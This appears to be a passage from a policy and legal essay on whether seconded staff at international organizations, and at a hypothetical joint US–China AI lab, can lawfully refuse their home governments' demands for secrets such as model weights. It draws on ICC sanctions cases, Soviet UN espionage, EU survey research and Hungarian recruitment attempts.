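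Three ICC judges have therefore relied mainly on other arguments. Reine Alapini-Gansou, Solomy Balungi Bossa and Kimberly Prost, who come from Benin, Uganda and Canada respectively, sued in New York on 24 June 2026, according to Reuters' *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (2026). The *Prost v. Trump complaint* (2026) challenges their designation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President his sanctions powers. According to Just Security, the judges argue that no genuine emergency exists and that the government violated the Fifth Amendment and the rules for administrative decisions. They describe the sanctions as close to a "financial death penalty" because they have lost banking services, credit cards and, in some cases, health insurance.

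The judges' case could matter more to international staff than the advisers' victories, because a ruling that the President exceeded the statute would not depend on whether the people he sanctioned were American or whether their work counted as speech. But American courts usually defer to a President who declares a foreign-affairs emergency, and the judges' foreign nationality may weaken their constitutional claims.

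### From individual officials to the whole court

The United States extended the sanctions while these cases were pending. On 18 August 2026 it added Tomoko Akane, the Japanese president of the ICC, and Abdoulaye Seye, a Senegalese trial lawyer, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026). By Just Security's count, it had then sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors and Khan, who had lost his post in July through a disciplinary process unrelated to the sanctions. ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer* (2026) reported that the court called the new measures a "flagrant attack" on its independence. Seye's designation is more worrying for ordinary staff because he is an employee who works on the cases he is given, whereas the court's member states elect its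 judges and chief prosecutor.

On 9 October the US government sanctioned the ICC itself. Until then, an American in a part of the court with no listed officials could argue that her work served no one on the sanctions list, but now her employer is on it. The Treasury issued four general licences at the same time. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), they cover information technology, the pension plan, matters involving detainees and, for 180 days, activities needed to keep the court running. The State Department described the 180 days as time for the court's members to make progress on American concerns.

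*US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions as part of drive* (Lee, 2026) describes the same period as a deadline for American companies and individuals to wind down their business with the court. Akane promised that the court would continue its work and asked its members for support. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that either the ICC would end its threats "or we will end the ICC".

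The position of the court's American employees depends on what happens before the 180 days run out in early April 2027. Some may have individual licences that last longer, but the government issued at least some of these before it sanctioned the court itself, and they may not cover the new restrictions. The others could apply for a licence, sue, relying on the advisers' cases, or resign. The ICC cannot solve the problem by ordering them to keep working, because it cannot protect them from arrest when they land in New York.

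## How often do international staff act for their home governments?

Nobody knows how often international staff act for their home governments, because those who do have strong reasons to hide it. The frequency seems to depend heavily on the home state. In the 1980s the Soviet Union apparently expected all its nationals at the UN to help its intelligence services. At the European Commission, however, most national experts who answered a survey put the Commission first. No published research appears to have measured what international staff do when an intelligence officer asks them for secrets.

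### Can a person with loyalties act impartially?

People were debating whether international civil servants could be impartial before there were data on how they behaved. Hammarskjöld took Khrushchev's remark about neutral men from an article by Walter Lippmann, an American columnist who had interviewed Khrushchev in Moscow. Lippmann concluded that the Soviet government no longer believed in impartial civil servants. Hammarskjöld was not certain that this was the Soviet view, but he had a personal reason to answer it: Moscow was accusing him of bias in running the UN's operation in the Congo.

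He argued that a person with loyalties can still act neutrally, and compared the international official to a judge, who has the same duty to keep personal sympathies out of the work. He said officials facing a controversial decision should look for guidance beyond their own conscience, in the Charter, general principles of law and the decisions of the UN's main organs, and should report to those organs as fully as possible. He admitted that some personal judgment would remain.

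Khrushchev's premise is probably true, but his conclusion does not follow from it. A tax inspector who hates the government can still apply the right rate. How much convictions affect conduct depends on how much discretion the job allows and whether anyone checks the work.

The comparison with judges works better for a career official than for someone on secondment. A judge normally has secure tenure, gives reasons in public and steps aside when a case involves her own employer. The researcher at the joint AI lab has to answer a request from the government that controls her next job, and she cannot step aside. A higher court can also read and correct a biased judgment, but nobody at the lab can review a dinner conversation they don't know about.

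Hammarskjöld also argued that if respect for law and truth brings an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of neutrality. That may have been true of him, but a biased official could say the same thing. A government's anger at an official is therefore poor evidence of either neutrality or bias.

### Soviet staff in the 1980s

The most detailed public account of a state directing its nationals on an international staff is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985). It counts 773 Soviet nationals in the UN system in 1984, including 469 at the UN itself, 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency and 59 at UNESCO. The committee said that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers and that the KGB and GRU, the civilian and military intelligence services, had co-opted many others.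 All Soviets in the Secretariat had to respond to KGB requests for help.

Most requests were fairly modest. The KGB usually asked for information about political or economic conditions in the home countries of UN diplomats or colleagues. Sometimes it told an employee to contact a particular person and report back. Soviet staff also had to report every contact with foreigners, including work meetings, so they avoided being seen with Western friends in the UN's restaurants and coffee shops. Each wrote an annual report for Moscow estimating how valuable their UN post was to the Soviet operation.

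The committee describes Soviet control over almost every part of these people's careers. Moscow nominated them, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them, and the Soviet mission supervised and evaluated them. They handed over their entire UN salaries and got back the pay of a diplomat of the same rank plus 10 per cent. A few years later, China made similar demands of its verbatim reporters.

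US intelligence agencies wrote the report for the committee, and they do not explain how they arrived at the estimate of a quarter. It is also unclear what total they used, because they sometimes use "Secretariat" for the UN itself and sometimes for the whole UN system. A quarter could therefore mean about 120 officers or more than 190. The agencies also wanted a policy response, since they call for systematic Western opposition to Soviet placements.

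A paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cites an FBI estimate that about 30 per cent of Soviet UN employees were KGB officers. The two figures are close, but both came from American agencies that presumably shared information, so neither independently confirms the other. The head count is probably more reliable than the estimate of spies. The CIA's *Soviets in the UN System* (1984) included a directory of Soviet and East European staff. An agency can compile such a list largely from the UN's own records, but it needs secret sources or surveillance to identify the intelligence officers on it.

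Some cases support the general picture. According to the committee, a GRU officer who worked as a UN librarian met a civilian employee of the US military at a librarians' conference in 1973, and a year later offered to pay for classified documents. Another, Kirill Chekotillo, visited American research institutes while posing as a German who worked for the UN on the law of the sea. He resigned after the United States complained to the Secretary-General. American courts had also convicted Soviet employees of the UN of espionage.

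Moscow collected Soviet officials' salaries and made them report their lunches, which suggests that it could not rely on their conviction, so this evidence does not prove that Khrushchev was right about human nature. The committee notes that before 1954 the Soviet government sent few people to the Secretariat, partly because it feared that international status would lead to defections. The fear had some basis, since Arkady Shevchenko, the under-secretary-general who was the most senior Soviet on the staff, defected in 1978 after secretly passing information to the CIA. He had broken with his home government, but he was not independent in the way the oath describes, because he was taking requests from another government.

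The Soviet record shows that an oath has little effect when the home state chooses the staff, sets their real pay and decides what happens to them afterwards. The report's account of scientific staff is the most relevant to an AI lab. Many of those who came from the Soviet state committee for science and technology and its associated academic institutes were intelligence personnel or had been co-opted. They photocopied technical literature at the UN's expense and shipped it home by the box. As they rose to direct research programmes, they set up databases on subjects that interested Moscow.

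### Wu Hongbo and the posts that states keep

Senior officials rarely admit in public that they put their own country first, but Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat and former UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, did so on Chinese television. He said he had represented China's interests in the job, and gave as an example the removal of Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur campaigner based in Germany, from a UN forum on indigenous issues. UNPO's *Former High-Ranking UN Official represented Chinese state interests at UN* (2019) dates the speech to 25 April of that year.

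The incident was already public when Wu explained in the speech who had wanted Isa out and why. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Rights Abuses Infect UN* (2017), Isa had full accreditation for the forum in New York in April 2017, and he said that UN security officers confronted him in a hallway after he left the meeting room. The World Uyghur Congress, which Isa led, called Wu's conduct a violation of Article 100, according to the news site European Interest.

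Both organizations were parties to the dispute, since Isa was also a vice-president of UNPO, which represents peoples without their own state. Wu may also have exaggerated his part for an audience at home. Still, the speech is strong evidence about attitudes, because he evidently expected Chinese viewers to admire conduct that the UN's rules forbade. He did not describe passing on secrets or obeying a particular order. He had left the UN by the time the speech attracted attention, so the UN could no longer dismiss him. It does not appear to have announced an inquiry.

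Another Chinese diplomat, Liu Zhenmin, had already taken over the department. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* explains that the General Assembly has a general rule that a national of one state should not succeed a compatriot in a senior post, and that no state should have a monopoly on such posts. Other countries also benefit when the UN ignores the rule. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) associates peacekeeping with France, political affairs with the United States, counter-terrorism with Russia and humanitarian affairs with the United Kingdom. A succession of compatriots suggests that the governments concerned expect some benefit, but it does not prove that any of the officials took instructions.

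In the late 1990s, journalists and a former weapons inspector, Scott Ritter, alleged that American intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission searching for Iraq's banned weapons, as cover for its own espionage. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts lent by governments. When the Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999, it specified that the new body's staff would be international civil servants subject to Article 100. The Council evidently thought their status mattered, although a change of status cannot by itself stop an inspector from passing information to a former employer.

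### What seconded experts say about themselves

The best survey evidence comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive. *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) reports on a web survey sent to all 1,098 seconded national experts working there in early 2011. About 400 of them, a little over a third, answered.

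The researchers asked the experts how far they felt they acted as representatives of the Commission in their daily work, and how far as representatives of their country's government. They subtracted the second score from the first, so a positive number meant that the expert leaned towards the Commission and zero meant equal attachment to both. In a similar pair of questions, they asked whose interests the experts emphasized when putting forward a proposal. The experts tended to lean towards the Commission on both measures.

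Trondal and colleagues also tested the "revolving door" theory, that people who expect to go home stay loyal to their home employer to protect their prospects. They found only weak support for it. The experts' answers were more clearly related to their treatment at work, and those who thought the Commission treated them like its permanent staff identified more with it. Equal treatment may create loyalty, but people who already feel loyal may also be less likely to notice slights, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

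These results are encouraging for Hammarskjöld's side, because seconded experts are the staff one would least expect to be independent. But *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission* (Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, 2016) later found that experts from countries that prefer to keep powers at national level more often saw themselves as their government's representatives. All of these experts were under the same rule, so the difference must come from something they brought with them or from how their governments chose them.

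The literature also provides less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests, because two of them use the same 2011 survey. *On Trojan Horses and revolving doors* (2015) is the peer-reviewed article on the experts' independence, and *Instrumental calculation, cognitive role-playing, or both?* (2012) examines whether self-interest or socialization better explains how the experts see their role.

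Self-reported loyalty is reasonable evidence about ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about secret demands. Someone who drafts fishing rules probably knows whether she thinks of herself as Danish or European while doing it, and has little reason to lie. But the survey had no question about whether an intelligence officer had ever approached the expert, and an expert who was helping one would have had good reason not to reveal it on a web form. Such people may also have been less likely to respond.

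Averages can also hide a few people who act for their home states. If four of the 400 respondents had been passing documents to their governments, the results would have looked almost the same. A few such people may be tolerable in an office that drafts regulations, where many people revise each text, but at a joint AI lab a single employee could copy the model weights for their government.

A better survey would help only a little. Researchers who ask about illegal or embarrassing conduct sometimes tell each respondent to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails, so that no individual "yes" is incriminating. If a share *p* of the staff has complied with a secret request, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so doubling the observed share and subtracting one gives an estimate of *p*. But the coin adds so much noise that,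 with 400 respondents, the standard error is about five percentage points, and researchers could not distinguish a staff in which nobody had complied from one in which 2 per cent had. Even if all 1,098 experts had replied, the standard error would have been about three points.

### What an official's nationality reveals

Research on nationality avoids self-reporting by looking at who gets which job. It covers many organizations over long periods, but it mostly measures what governments want from appointments and seldom what officials do once appointed.

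One simple measure of a country's representation divides its share of senior posts by its share of the world's population. For the roughly 80 most senior posts in the UN Secretariat between 1947 and 2007, small, rich democracies ranked highest, led by Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. China held about 1 per cent of the posts on average. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together increased their share from 41 per cent in 1965 to 45 per cent in 2005, while their share of the world's population fell from 18 to 13 per cent.

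The best predictor of a country's success in winning senior posts was its investment in diplomacy. When its share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. Governments probably work hard for these jobs partly because they expect the holders to keep some attachment to their home country, but they may also want prestige, a reward for a retiring minister or an accessible contact. The Nordic countries' success could be evidence that the oath works, if other states accept Nordic officials because they trust them to be fair.

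More recent data come closer to measuring conduct. Across 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022, a country's professional staff in an agency grew about 4 per cent a year faster while one of its nationals was head or deputy head. A country that started with 100 professionals would gain about 20 extra in five years. The estimate compares the same country in the same agency over time, so it is not explained by some countries always being influential. Support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, showed no such effect.

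Favouritism is only one possible explanation. The leader's home country also tended to give the agency more voluntary funding, and donors often get to supply people for the programmes they pay for. A director who hires compatriots with their government's money may not be breaking any rule. A joint lab should still expect a change of director to affect who works there.

In more than 1,600 senior appointments across the UN system between 1950 and 2022, populist governments of powerful states were more likely than others to put forward underqualified people. This may be because they value loyalty above competence, but it could equally reflect patronage or contempt for the organization. Nationality data cannot show which explanation is right, and they are even less informative about espionage, because staffing tables do not record whether an official copies files for her government.

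### Those who refused and those nobody caught

Hungary's attempts to recruit its own nationals at the European Commission are unusual because people who refused have described them. *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán's Secret Brussels Spy Network* (Panyi, 2025) draws on interviews with more than a dozen insiders and with officials whom Hungarian intelligence had tried to recruit. According to one source, the service examined the background of every Hungarian at the Commission who might be useful. Officers posing as diplomats then offered money or career help, or appealed to patriotism.

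In early 2014 a Commission official agreed to go to Budapest for what he thought was a consultation at the foreign ministry. At short notice the meeting moved to a café in a shopping mall, where a stranger asked him for internal Commission documents. He refused and left. Another official, whose identity Panyi protects, met a friendly Hungarian diplomat several times a year between 2015 and 2017 and came to realize that the diplomat was an intelligence officer. The official declined only when asked to sign a recruitment paper, and remained willing to meet the officer.

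The second official is hard to classify. The official did refuse to sign, but the two had been meeting for two years, and the officer had also been asking for gossip from inside the Commission. Any figure for how often staff "comply" would depend on whether such conversations count.

Some staff reported the approaches, with mixed results. One of the Hungarian officers later joined an EU counterintelligence unit as a seconded national expert. Two Commission officials who recognized the officer's name warned the security department. The department thanked them but did not consider the matter serious, and pointed out that the secondment was about to end.

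The Commission opened an inquiry after the story appeared. In May 2026 it found no evidence that Hungary had recruited any Commission staff, according to Zsiros (2026), in *EU clears Hungary's Várhelyi in Brussels spying probe*. It also found no evidence of wrongdoing by Olivér Várhelyi, now a European commissioner, who headed the Hungarian mission for part of the period and denied knowing about the network. The Commission's internal report confirmed that the network had existed and had approached Hungarian staff, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU investigation confirms spy network at Hungarian diplomatic mission in Brussels* (2026).

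The finding about recruitment is weaker than it sounds, because the Commission acknowledged that its investigative tools were limited and it has no power to open Hungarian intelligence files. One of Panyi's sources said that officers usually met successful recruits back in Hungary, which suggests that there were some, but the journalists could not establish how many. The best evidence is probably in Budapest, where a new government took office in May 2026.

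Selection bias affects every known case of this kind, including the Hungarian one. Suppose governments approach 100 international officials and 50 comply. If investigators catch one in ten of those who comply, and half of those who refuse report the approach, the organization will learn of five people who complied and 25 who refused. It will conclude that five in six officials who are approached refuse, when the true figure is one in two. Criminal prosecutions bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because officials who quietly refuse are never prosecuted.

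The distortion also differs by country. A Hungarian official in Brussels could report an approach from her government without obviously breaking Hungarian law. A Chinese official has a legal duty to keep intelligence work secret, so her refusal is less likely to become known. Comparing the known cases would therefore make Chinese staff look less independent than Hungarian staff even if both refused equally often. If a joint AI lab heard of no approaches in its first five years, its director could not tell whether no government had asked, everyone had refused, or someone had handed over the model weights.

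## Could a researcher seconded to a joint AI lab lawfully refuse?

The lab's rules would allow a seconded researcher to refuse almost any intelligence demand from her home state, and would usually require her to. International law would mostly support her, and so would the host state's criminal law if the host is not her home state. Whether she could lawfully refuse under her home state's law depends on the country. An American could turn down an informal request without committing an offence, but a Chinese researcher would probably breach a legal duty by refusing, though the penalty is uncertain.

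These answers assume a lab with strong legal foundations. It is a treaty organization that both China and the United States have joined, and it runs its own servers in a third state, such as Switzerland. The treaty contains both halves of Article 100, makes the lab's property and archives inviolable, and gives staff functional immunity even against their home states. The staff rules copy the UN's oath and duty of discretion. No such lab exists, so no court has ruled on any of these cases. The answers marked "inferred" extend a statute or judgment to facts it did not involve.

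| Demand | Lab's rules | International law | Host-state law (third state) | Home-state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China asks its national to copy model weights | She must refuse | The demand breaches the treaty, and immunity covers her refusal (inferred) | Copying is probably a crime | Refusal probably breaches a duty; the penalty is uncertain (inferred) |
| An American engineer receives an order for stored data | She must refer it to the lab | The order breaches the lab's inviolability (inferred) | Obeying may be a crime (inferred) | She may contest the order, but defying a court is contempt unless it accepts her immunity (inferred) |
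| Either state asks for an informal briefing on return | She must not disclose non-public information | Her support is weaker because she has left the staff (inferred) | Disclosure may be a crime, but the host can seldom enforce its law | China: as for the weights. United States: she may refuse, at some risk to her job or clearance |
| The demand includes an order not to tell the lab | She should report it | The secrecy order is probably a breach in itself (inferred) | She may report it | China: reporting may be a serious crime (inferred). United States: it depends on the order |

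### Copying the weights for China

The researcher can reach the weights only through her position, so the duty of discretion forbids her to hand them over. Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code also makes it a crime to make a business secret available to a foreign official agency, if the secret has a sufficient connection with Switzerland. The penalty can be up to three years in prison, or longer in serious cases. Functional immunity would not cover copying the weights.

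China would breach the lab's treaty as soon as its officer made the request. The Mazilu and Cumaraswamy opinions support a fairly strong inference that the researcher's immunity covers a refusal, because the lab's rules required her to refuse.

She has less to rely on in Chinese law. Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law lets the intelligence agencies ask citizens for "necessary" help, or "require" it in Du and Yu's translation (2020, *China Laws Portal*). She could argue that help "in accordance with law" cannot include help that breaches a treaty China has ratified. She could also argue that secret copying is unnecessary when China can ask for the same information through the lab's governing board. Both arguments are inferences from very general words, and the agency that wanted the weights would be the first to judge them. If it rejected them, it could punish her refusal as obstruction.

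Chinese law may also purport to bind more of the staff than the lab expects. In DigiChina's translation of the National Security Law, safeguarding sovereignty and territorial integrity is the duty of all Chinese citizens, "including Hong Kong and Macau compatriots, and Taiwan compatriots". A Taiwanese engineer might well reject being described as a Chinese citizen, but she could find the law hard to ignore if her husband worked in Shanghai.

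### An American order for stored data

An American engineer who looks after the lab's servers should first check whom the order names. If it names the lab, the director decides how to respond. If it names her, as an "employee" or "custodian" of a communications provider, she should still pass it to the director, because only the lab can waive its immunity.

An American researcher would have some time to resist a Section 702 directive. She could challenge it in the surveillance court before facing any punishment, and the court normally has to rule within weeks. A Chinese researcher has no such procedure.

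Her best argument there would be that the lab's treaty protects her, as the 1988 ruling on the Palestinian mission in New York suggests it might. If the court disagreed, she would have to comply or risk contempt.

In a criminal investigation, prosecutors would more likely seek a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on data that providers hold. The Act also limits what providers may disclose voluntarily. But its ban on giving customer records to government agencies, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2010), covers only services offered "to the public", and a lab that gives email accounts only to its own staff does not offer such a service. An engineer who volunteered her colleagues' records to an American agency might therefore not violate the Act, though she would be breaking her oath.

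Obeying the order could also break the host state's law. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission, and gathering evidence for foreign proceedings can qualify. In an EU country, under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order does not by itself justify a transfer of personal data unless an international agreement supports it. She could have to choose between being held in contempt in the United States and committing an offence in Switzerland.

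### A briefing after she returns

The conflict would probably most often take a much milder form. The researcher goes back to her institute, and her old supervisor takes her to lunch and asks what the lab is working on, without either of them mentioning intelligence.

Her duty of discretion continues after she leaves. She may discuss published results and use the skills she has acquired, but she may not reveal an unpublished training method. This distinction is hard to apply in AI research because much of an experienced researcher's value lies in knowing what does not work. If she tells the institute to avoid an approach because the lab wasted three months on it, she has disclosed a result. Avoiding that approach in her own project without saying why is probably only a use of her skill, though the institute benefits in much the same way.

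A non-compete clause would not solve this problem. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, and would use such clauses to keep scientists from joining similar projects after they leave. That makes some sense if no one else may do the work. At a lab with competitors, the clause could stop a secondee from returning to the job her secondment guarantees, and it would not stop her from sharing information in casual conversation.

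International law helps her less in this case than in the others. States promise not to influence staff in carrying out their responsibilities, and her only remaining responsibility is to keep quiet. She could argue that the promise covers that duty and that immunity for her official acts covers silence about them, but no court appears to have accepted either argument. Mazilu's case is a poor precedent because he was still preparing a report for the UN when Romania isolated him.

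A Chinese researcher would still be bound by Article 7, and an officer in Beijing could question her formally. An American could decline her supervisor's questions without committing a crime, but if she were a federal employee, her agency could discipline her for disobeying a proper instruction. US law protects most federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. A court might count the lab's treaty as law, but it would be harder to argue that the lab's staff rules qualify. The protection does not cover employees of the main intelligence agencies.

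### An order not to tell the lab

Most of the researcher's protection depends on the lab knowing about the demand. The director cannot certify that her refusal was an official act, or complain to her government, if he has never heard of the demand. If her government orders her to hide it from him, that is probably a separate breach of the treaty, because the government is instructing her how to behave towards her employer. This too is an inference, as no court has ruled on such an order.

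A Chinese researcher who reported the demand could face more than the intelligence law's penalties for disclosure. In China Daily's translation of the Counter-Espionage Law, espionage includes "accepting a task assigned by an espionage organization or its agent". If the lab's security office included officers from a rival state's intelligence service, Chinese investigators could try to treat her report as accepting such a task. Under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, illegally supplying state secrets to an organization abroad normally carries five to ten years in prison, with longer terms in especially serious cases.

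She could instead ask the lab, without giving a reason, to withdraw her access to the weights. She would then be unable to carry out the demand and would not have revealed it. An intelligence officer who learned of the request might still call it obstruction, but making it is probably the least risky way for her to keep her oath.

Whether an American engineer may tell the lab about a government request depends on the request's legal basis. If the lab received a Section 702 directive, its managers already know. If only the engineer received it, it is unclear whether the duty to protect the secrecy of the collection would stop her from telling her employer. The rules for national security letters are clearer, because they let a recipient tell a lawyer and anyone whose help is necessary to comply. An officer who asks for a favour without an order cannot legally require the engineer's silence,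 unless the request contains classified information that she has promised to protect.

### If the lab is a company or partnership

If the joint lab were a company or ordinary partnership, it would lack most of the support that international law gives a treaty organization. The researcher would have only a contract and no international office, so she could not call her refusal an official act.

The lab itself might also have to help the government. An American company cannot refuse a valid directive on the ground that its archives are inviolable. According to the Brennan Center, companies have "zero incentive" to stop cooperating with Section 702 even after its repeal. If the company decided to comply, its managers could tell the engineer to assist, and refusing would mean disobeying her employer as well as her government. A company under Chinese control could put a Chinese researcher in the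 same position.

Trade-secret law would still forbid her to take the weights for a government without the company's consent, but it would not help her refuse once the company had consented.

An EU body would give her intermediate protection. *Building CERN for AI*, a proposal from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, favours a Joint Undertaking, a form of partnership that EU law provides for research programmes, with member countries keeping ultimate control. EU officials and other staff have immunity for their official acts in every member state, whatever their nationality, so a French employee could plead it in a French court. But the proposed founders include partners outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which would have to accept that immunity separately. National experts on secondment might not count as EU staff for this purpose. China and the United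 States would have no obligations to the body unless they made their own agreements with it.

### Where the lab sits

The researcher is worst off if the lab is based in her home state. The state that wants the model weights would also decide whether to prosecute her for copying them, and it could detain her without waiting for her to come home on leave.

In China, the agencies could also act without the researcher's help. Article 17 of the National Intelligence Law, in the National People's Congress text, allows officers to requisition communications equipment and buildings from organizations and individuals and, if necessary, install their own equipment. A treaty that made the lab's premises inviolable would forbid this.

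A lab in California would have one advantage over a lab in Geneva. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the government may not use Section 702 to collect a message when it knows that the sender and all recipients are in the United States. This protects messages between colleagues in the same Californian building, but none of the Geneva lab's internal messages. However, the government could serve a directive on the Californian lab much more easily.

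A researcher has strong legal reasons to refuse if the joint lab is in a rival state. If a Chinese researcher at an American lab copied the model weights for Beijing, she could face up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on sabotage and hidden loyalties in AI systems, notes that the Act "clearly applies" where foreign governments are involved. Prosecutors need not prove that an official made a demand. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential files on the company's AI chips and computing systems.

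But the same seat would bring her under suspicion. If she reported an approach, American investigators would want to interview her and might try to recruit her. If she cooperated, the Chinese authorities could have grounds to treat her as a spy. An American who reported an approach at a lab in Shanghai would have a similar problem in reverse.

Hosting the lab in a third state avoids the worst of both situations, provided its computers are there too. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies without the United States or China. The partnership would minimize its use of computers that are in non-member states or under foreign ownership, though it could start by renting. The paper estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a new lab would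 be tempted to rent from American companies. An order for the lab's data could then go straight to the supplier, without the engineer in Geneva ever having a chance to refuse.

Leaving out the two largest AI powers also has a legal disadvantage. If China never joins the treaty, it makes no promise to leave the staff alone, so a Chinese researcher hired directly by the lab has no such promise to invoke. She would have to rely on the lab's rules and the host state's criminal law. Membership gives a government more opportunity to put its own people inside the lab, but it also obliges the government to respect their independence.

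### Why AI makes the conflict sharper

International staff have always had secrets that governments wanted, but few could carry off the main product of their organization. A physicist at CERN can take data home but not the accelerator. At an AI lab, the main product is a file. Weight files can run to terabytes, yet copying them is trivial for someone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

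One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy at ten gigabits per second and more than nine days at ten megabits per second, so a lab that throttles its connections has much more time to notice a theft.

Because one copy is enough, the lab's safety depends on its least reliable employee with access, not its average one. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so for a government. If *n* people have access, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 64 per cent for 50 people and 10 per cent for five. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a lab whose staff are loyal on average can still lose the model.

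A researcher can pass on much of a model's value without copying its weights. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper on possible international AI bodies, points out that participants in a joint safety project could also clone a model through access to its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to reproduce it. A researcher could bring home the model's answers for her institute to use in training its own model. The training methods she remembers may stay useful for longer than stolen weights, because a model soon falls behind, while the methods can be used to train its successors.

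A government that is behind in AI has good reason to want both the joint lab's technology and a description of its work. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes unreleased weights and training data as high-value targets and warns that stealing them can speed up a lagging country's development. A government that is ahead may care more about the description, because it needs to know whether the joint lab is catching up.

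Technical security protects files much better than it protects what people remember. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of protecting AI. Hardware that shields weights and code while they are in use ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-resistant module for weights ranked eighth. Neither would stop a researcher from telling someone why the lab changed its training method. They also call for personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, which would have to cover family ties as well as debts and past dishonesty.

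### What a member state may properly learn

Member states pay for the lab and are entitled to know a good deal about it. Through their delegates on the governing board, they could properly receive budgets, research plans, test results and accident reports. The lab decides what to release under rules that all the members have accepted, and each member knows what the others have received. A demand becomes improper when it bypasses the lab. If an officer of her government approaches the researcher privately, that government alone decides what it should have, and the other members do not find out.

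A researcher could breach her oath by emailing her ministry a description of the newest model's abilities on a Friday, even if the same description went to the board in a routine paper the following Monday. The private report matters because her government could use the few days' advantage, and because members would stop trusting the lab if they suspected one another of receiving such reports.

If a lab keeps its board well informed, its staff can easily answer many requests by suggesting that the officer ask the country's delegate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a suitable reporting system, although for a purely American project. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever it showed any of the specified abilities. A joint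 lab could send similar reports to all its members at once.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes much more sharing. A leading American lab would merge with a leading Chinese one, and each country would get its own version of every model. Goldstein and Salib argue that sharing would cost nothing, because software can be copied without limit, and that leaks between researchers from the two countries would be "a feature". If both governments received the model weights, neither would need to ask a secondee to steal them.

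The proposal does not discuss immunities or what staff would owe the lab. If the merged lab adopted the UN's duty of discretion unchanged, its researchers could break the rules by passing home the ideas the lab exists to spread. The lab's rules would have to specify what staff may share and with whom.

Governments would still have a motive to make secret demands even if the lab were this open. Goldstein and Salib worry that one country might build a better model in secret and share an inferior one. Each government would therefore want to know what its rival was doing elsewhere, and its researchers at the joint lab would work beside people who might know. An intelligence officer could ask the Chinese researcher what her American colleagues had let slip about their former employers. The board could not properly provide that information, so she would still be the obvious person to ask.

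### Does the right to refuse help someone with family at home?

A right that exists only in international law is of little use to a researcher whose family lives under the government she is refusing. Mazilu won his case in The Hague while he was still isolated in Romania. No treaty would reliably stop officials from cancelling her brother's business licence, and she might never be able to prove why they did it. If the threat is serious, she may comply even if her rights are clear.

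But governments do not always apply the same pressure. An intelligence officer told to collect whatever he can may lose interest in a researcher who answers that she could go to prison under the host state's criminal law. That answer is easier to give than a declaration that she puts the lab before her country, because it does not make her appear disloyal.

Her legal position also affects how others can help her afterwards. Like the UNESCO staff who defied an American loyalty board, she would have a claim if the lab punished her for refusing. If the director kept her on under a new contract, he would have a good answer to any complaint from her government. None of this protects her parents, but she need not lose her career as well.

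Being unable to comply may protect the researcher better than a right to refuse. If nobody at the lab can copy the weights on their own, an intelligence officer gains little by threatening her family to get them. The lab should apply this limit to everyone with access. Applying it only to Chinese nationals would insult them and miss colleagues of other nationalities who have relatives in China or debts at home.

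### Would governments send only people who comply?

A government could second people who are willing to help it, and a right to refuse would not restrain them. The Soviet Union tried to do this at the UN. A state that controls passports can also prevent its less compliant scientists from applying for posts on their own.

However, it is hard for a government to select people who will stay loyal. The Soviet government chose both Shevchenko and Yakimetz, and both broke with it. The three Chinese verbatim reporters had taken a training course in Beijing before they refused to hand over their salaries. People change during years abroad, and a government cannot always predict what it will later ask of them.

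A government that wants to benefit from the lab's science has to send good scientists, who may have the most offers elsewhere. If it sends loyal but mediocre ones, a lab that hires on merit can turn them down. The lab may not even need government nominees. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many could join as individuals, without a ministry's recommendation.

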